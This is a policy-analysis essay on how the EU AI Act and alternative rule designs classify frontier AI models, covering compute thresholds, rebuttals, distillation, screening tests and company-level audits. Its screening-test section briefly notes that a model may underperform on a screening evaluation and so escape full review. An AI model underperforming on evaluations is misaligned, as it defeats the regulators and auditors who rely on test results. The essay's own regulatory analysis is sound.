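A provider whose model the Commission designated by judgment can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider whose model crossed the 10^25 threshold and whose arguments against designation failed. That provider depends on whatever conditions the Commission wrote into its decision. It is odd that the threshold, which is a cruder test than the Commission's judgment, leaves providers with a less clear route to reassessment.

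The compliance deadline also depends on what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider sells later versions under new names. A much stronger version released in late 2026 could have until August 2027 to comply because it counts as the older model. The Commission concedes that outsiders may need non-public technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

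### Whether the Commission has decided a case

Some secondary reports describe a first designation under the AI Act in May 2026, but the Commission's own pages don't confirm it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a fact page from that month, gives an address for notices and says the threshold is under review, but names no model. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that by around August the AI Office had received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, which the page calls its first tool of choice. It mentions neither a designation nor a successful rebuttal.

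As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly confirmed any rebuttal or designation, but it may have made decisions that these pages don't show. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. A provider whose rebuttal succeeded might also not want to publicize a finding that its model was unremarkable.

This designation is easy to confuse with one under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had until the end of November to comply. The act's threshold is 45 million monthly users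 in the EU, so the designation shows that ChatGPT has many users, not that the Commission has judged the abilities of the models behind it.

The first enforcement test of the AI rules concerned incidents at laboratories, not classification, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### Three invented models

Suppose a rule aims to put duties on models whose abilities match those of the most advanced ones, and it must classify three models. The *lean* model took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has leading abilities. The *ordinary* model took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and has unremarkable abilities. The *derived* model took only 10^24 FLOP, but its developer built it from a much stronger model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and it kept most of that model's abilities. A perfect rule would cover the lean and derived models but not the ordinary one.

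| Design | Lean model | Ordinary model | Derived model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian form, cutoff at 10^25 | Missed; nobody may examine it | Examined, then released | Missed; nobody may examine it |
| Presumption at 10^25, with no designation | Missed | Wrongly covered until the provider proves its case | Missed |
| Filter at 5 × 10^23, then tests | Covered | Tested, then released | Covered if the tests are good |
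| Guided discretion | Covered if officials notice it | Left alone unless officials misjudge it | Covered if officials notice it |
| EU AI Act | Covered only after designation | Wrongly covered until the provider proves its case | Depends on who built it and how |

The last cell of the table depends on who used the extra 10^24 FLOP to train the stronger model further. If the company that made the model did, the result is legally the same model and already carries the duties. If another company did, it used a sixtieth of the original compute, far below the one-third at which a modifier normally becomes a provider. That company has no systemic-risk duties, although the original provider still has them for the original model.

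The developer could instead have trained a new, small model on the stronger one's answers. The compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count toward the small model's total, so the small model stays below 10^25. But the guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell what counts as one model. If one company made both models, it and the Commission could reasonably disagree about whether they are the same model.

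The provider of the ordinary model has a fairly easy case on the facts, because mediocre benchmark scores are easy to produce and a company gains nothing by faking them except an exemption. But the provider bears the burden of proof and is the one harmed by delay. For the lean model, the Commission would have to build the case itself, from documents it requests and evaluations it runs or commissions. Under the filter, neither side has to prove much beforehand. The provider only has to submit to the test, and the argument is then about whether the test was any good.

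Each design would also lead to different lawsuits. In the Italian form, a company could dispute only the count, and counting methods differ enough to make that worthwhile near the threshold. Under the presumption, the dispute would likely be about the comparison. The Act refers to abilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, but it doesn't specify how many models belong in that group or how close a match has to be. If the best model scores 166 on some index, a lawyer could argue either way about one that scores 155.

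A provider might also challenge the Commission's reading of Article 52, which refers to a model's "specific characteristics" without limiting them to abilities. A company that gives a powerful model only to a few hospitals could argue that its narrow release is such a characteristic. The guidelines weigh against this argument, but they aren't binding, and the EU's courts would make the final decision.

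Under guided discretion, the obvious complaint is unequal treatment, as a designated company would ask why a rival with similar scores was not designated. Because the seven criteria have no weights, almost any decision could be both justified and attacked. Lawsuits over the filter would concern the test, such as whether the testers gave the model suitable tools or enough time.

Nobody is likely to sue over the lean model's exemption, since outsiders may not know how strong the model is. This is the main reason to keep something like the scientific panel's alert in any rule that uses a cutoff, because the panel can raise concerns on behalf of people who have no legal case of their own.

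### Screening first, then testing

The filter is the only one of the four designs that handles all three models without relying on an official to notice something. It is also the closest to the advice Bommasani and colleagues gave California. They accepted compute only as a first screen and would match the measure to the law's purpose. They would measure performance on tests of dangerous abilities for a law against misuse, and how widely people use the model for a law about large-scale disruption.

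The report calls test results and observed impact promising, but admits that nobody has settled which evaluations are trustworthy enough to carry legal consequences. It suggests that government testing institutes and companies' own safety frameworks could provide a starting point. Outsiders who commented on a draft disagreed about compute thresholds. Some thought them useful and necessary, and others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly, though all accepted that compute has significant flaws as a measure.

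A quick screening test can save a lot of evaluation work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 new models a year pass the filter and 10 of them have leading abilities. The screening test takes one person five working days, and it flags 95% of the leading models and 10% of the others. It would therefore flag about 18 or 19 models, roughly half of them by mistake. If a thorough evaluation takes five people three months, evaluating the flagged models would take about 23 years of staff time, and the 100 screening tests would add a little over two. Evaluating all 100 models thoroughly would take 125 years of staff time. The same pattern holds with other figures as long as the screening test takes little staff time and leading models are rare.

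A weakness of this design is that a developer who expects the screening test can prepare for it, and a model that underperforms on that test never reaches the full evaluation. The regulator would need to fully evaluate some unflagged models chosen at random, perhaps two or three a year, to find out how often the screening test misses something.

American state laws give officials almost no discretion over which models the law covers. In Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would give a federal regulator more, but how useful that discretion is would depend on the drafting. A regulator that may judge only models above a threshold has the same limit as an Italian committee, however strong its powers over those models. A regulator that may also choose to cover smaller models needs published criteria, so that companies know what to prepare for and courts have a standard to hold it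 to.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A drafter could avoid some of these disputes by attaching the duties to the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should assess a developer's safety and security practices as a whole. They say risk comes from how software, computing hardware and governance interact, so evaluating one model in isolation can give the wrong answer. A model that the company uses only internally can also lead to harm, for example if someone steals it.

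The company-wide approach clearly makes classification easier, because regulators no longer have to decide whether a release is a new model, whether a distilled model belongs to its parent, or which operations belong to which training run. Erben and colleagues treat such questions as typical difficulties of model-focused regulation. If the company behind the lean model is already subject to the duties, it hardly matters that this run stayed below 10^25 operations.

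The difficulty is choosing the companies. American law treats banks with at least $250 billion in assets as systemically important, which makes sense because a bank's assets are a fair guide to the damage its failure would do. Headcount and revenue are much less informative about an AI developer, as Bommasani and colleagues warned. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by some conventional measures. The researchers object to customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works, which does not rule out a measure designed for the industry.

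The threshold could apply to a company's total training compute over a year. Suppose the developer of the lean model also trained two others in the same year, at 0.8 and 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Its total would be 2.4 × 10^25, so a company-level threshold of 10^25 a year would cover it, though none of its models exceeds the European threshold. The rule would still miss a small firm that built only the derived model. It would also cover a retailer that trained hundreds of small models to predict sales, unless the law counted only general-purpose models. The law would also have to add up the compute of affiliated companies, as California already does with revenue. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the threshold by splitting its training among subsidiaries.

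Brundage and colleagues use a definition of "frontier" that moves with the field, covering systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, according to how much the auditor can check without relying on the company's word. The two highest aren't yet technically feasible. All frontier developers would start at the lowest level, and those closest to the state of the art would soon move to the next, which requires more access to non-public information. Under this graded rule, the judgment about a company's rank affects only how closely it is audited, so a mistake there would do less damage than a mistake about whether it is audited at all.

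### Dozens of cases instead of 59,149

The EU has far fewer AI models to consider than Italy's committees had applications. If the rough extrapolation to 69 models above 10^25 is right, the Commission's evaluation unit of 36 people could spend about 830 working hours a year on each. An Italian committee of five would have spent five hours on an application if each member gave it one hour.

The comparison makes the regulator look better placed than it is. By the assumption used above, a thorough evaluation takes about 2,000 hours, and the unit has other work. Models also change after release, whereas a candidate's publications stay as they are. But the European rule requires judgment only when a provider contests the presumption or the Commission considers a designation, which might be ten cases a year. With so few, officials could read everything, ask questions and write proper reasons. On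 workload alone, judgment is much more feasible here than it was in Italy.

With so few cases, however, nobody can check for bias from the outcomes alone. Marzolla could show that Italian committees applied different standards because each had hundreds of applicants. Suppose four European and four American companies contest their classification, and the Commission accepts the arguments of three European companies and one American. Picking four of the eight at random would produce at least three European successes 24% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence of bias. Outsiders would have to read the reasons for each decision to know whether it was fair, but Article 52 requires the Commission to publish only a list of models.

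Few cases also means few companies, each with a great deal to lose. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales, and it can order the provider to withdraw a model from the market. Unlike an Italian candidate for associate professor, a company facing those penalties can afford to spend millions on lawyers, economists and its own experts. It will also deal with the same officials again next year. The AI Office's preference for private dialogues is reasonable when the rules are new, since companies probably share more when they aren't facing a penalty, but lobbying is also hardest to see in private dialogues.

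The most important choice in the design is therefore probably what happens when officials do nothing. If a lobbied or overworked Commission puts off its decisions, the ordinary model stays under duties it doesn't need and the lean model stays free of duties it should have. Delay costs the ordinary model's provider money, so that company will press for an answer, while the lean model's provider will be happy to wait for years. A drafter who expects a weak regulator should prefer a presumption with a fairly low number, because the duties then stay in force until somebody acts. The rule should also set a deadline for answering rebuttals, which the EU rule lacks, so that companies with ordinary models don't pay for the regulator's backlog.

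A shortage of expertise is harder to fix by drafting. Several people who commented on the California report doubted that the state had the technical knowledge to regulate AI, and a few were pessimistic about meaningful oversight of any kind. Under the EU's amendments of July 2026, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The clause is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum. The same amendments gave the AI Office new work, including sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models, and those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Any extra resources may go to this new work.

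Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, or used to. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would impose a cooling-off period on people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor. These protections are sensible and would also suit a regulator's advisers, but each of them shrinks the pool of people who can do the work, which Brundage and colleagues say has to grow quickly.

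A regulator with few cases can at least have two separate teams decide each contested case before they compare notes, which Italy lacked the resources to do. If each team spends 200 hours reviewing the provider's evidence, ten cases a year take 4,000 hours, about 7% of a 36-person unit's time. When the teams disagree, the case needs more evidence. If they disagree often, the criteria are too vague, and the regulator can rewrite them before a court redefines them.
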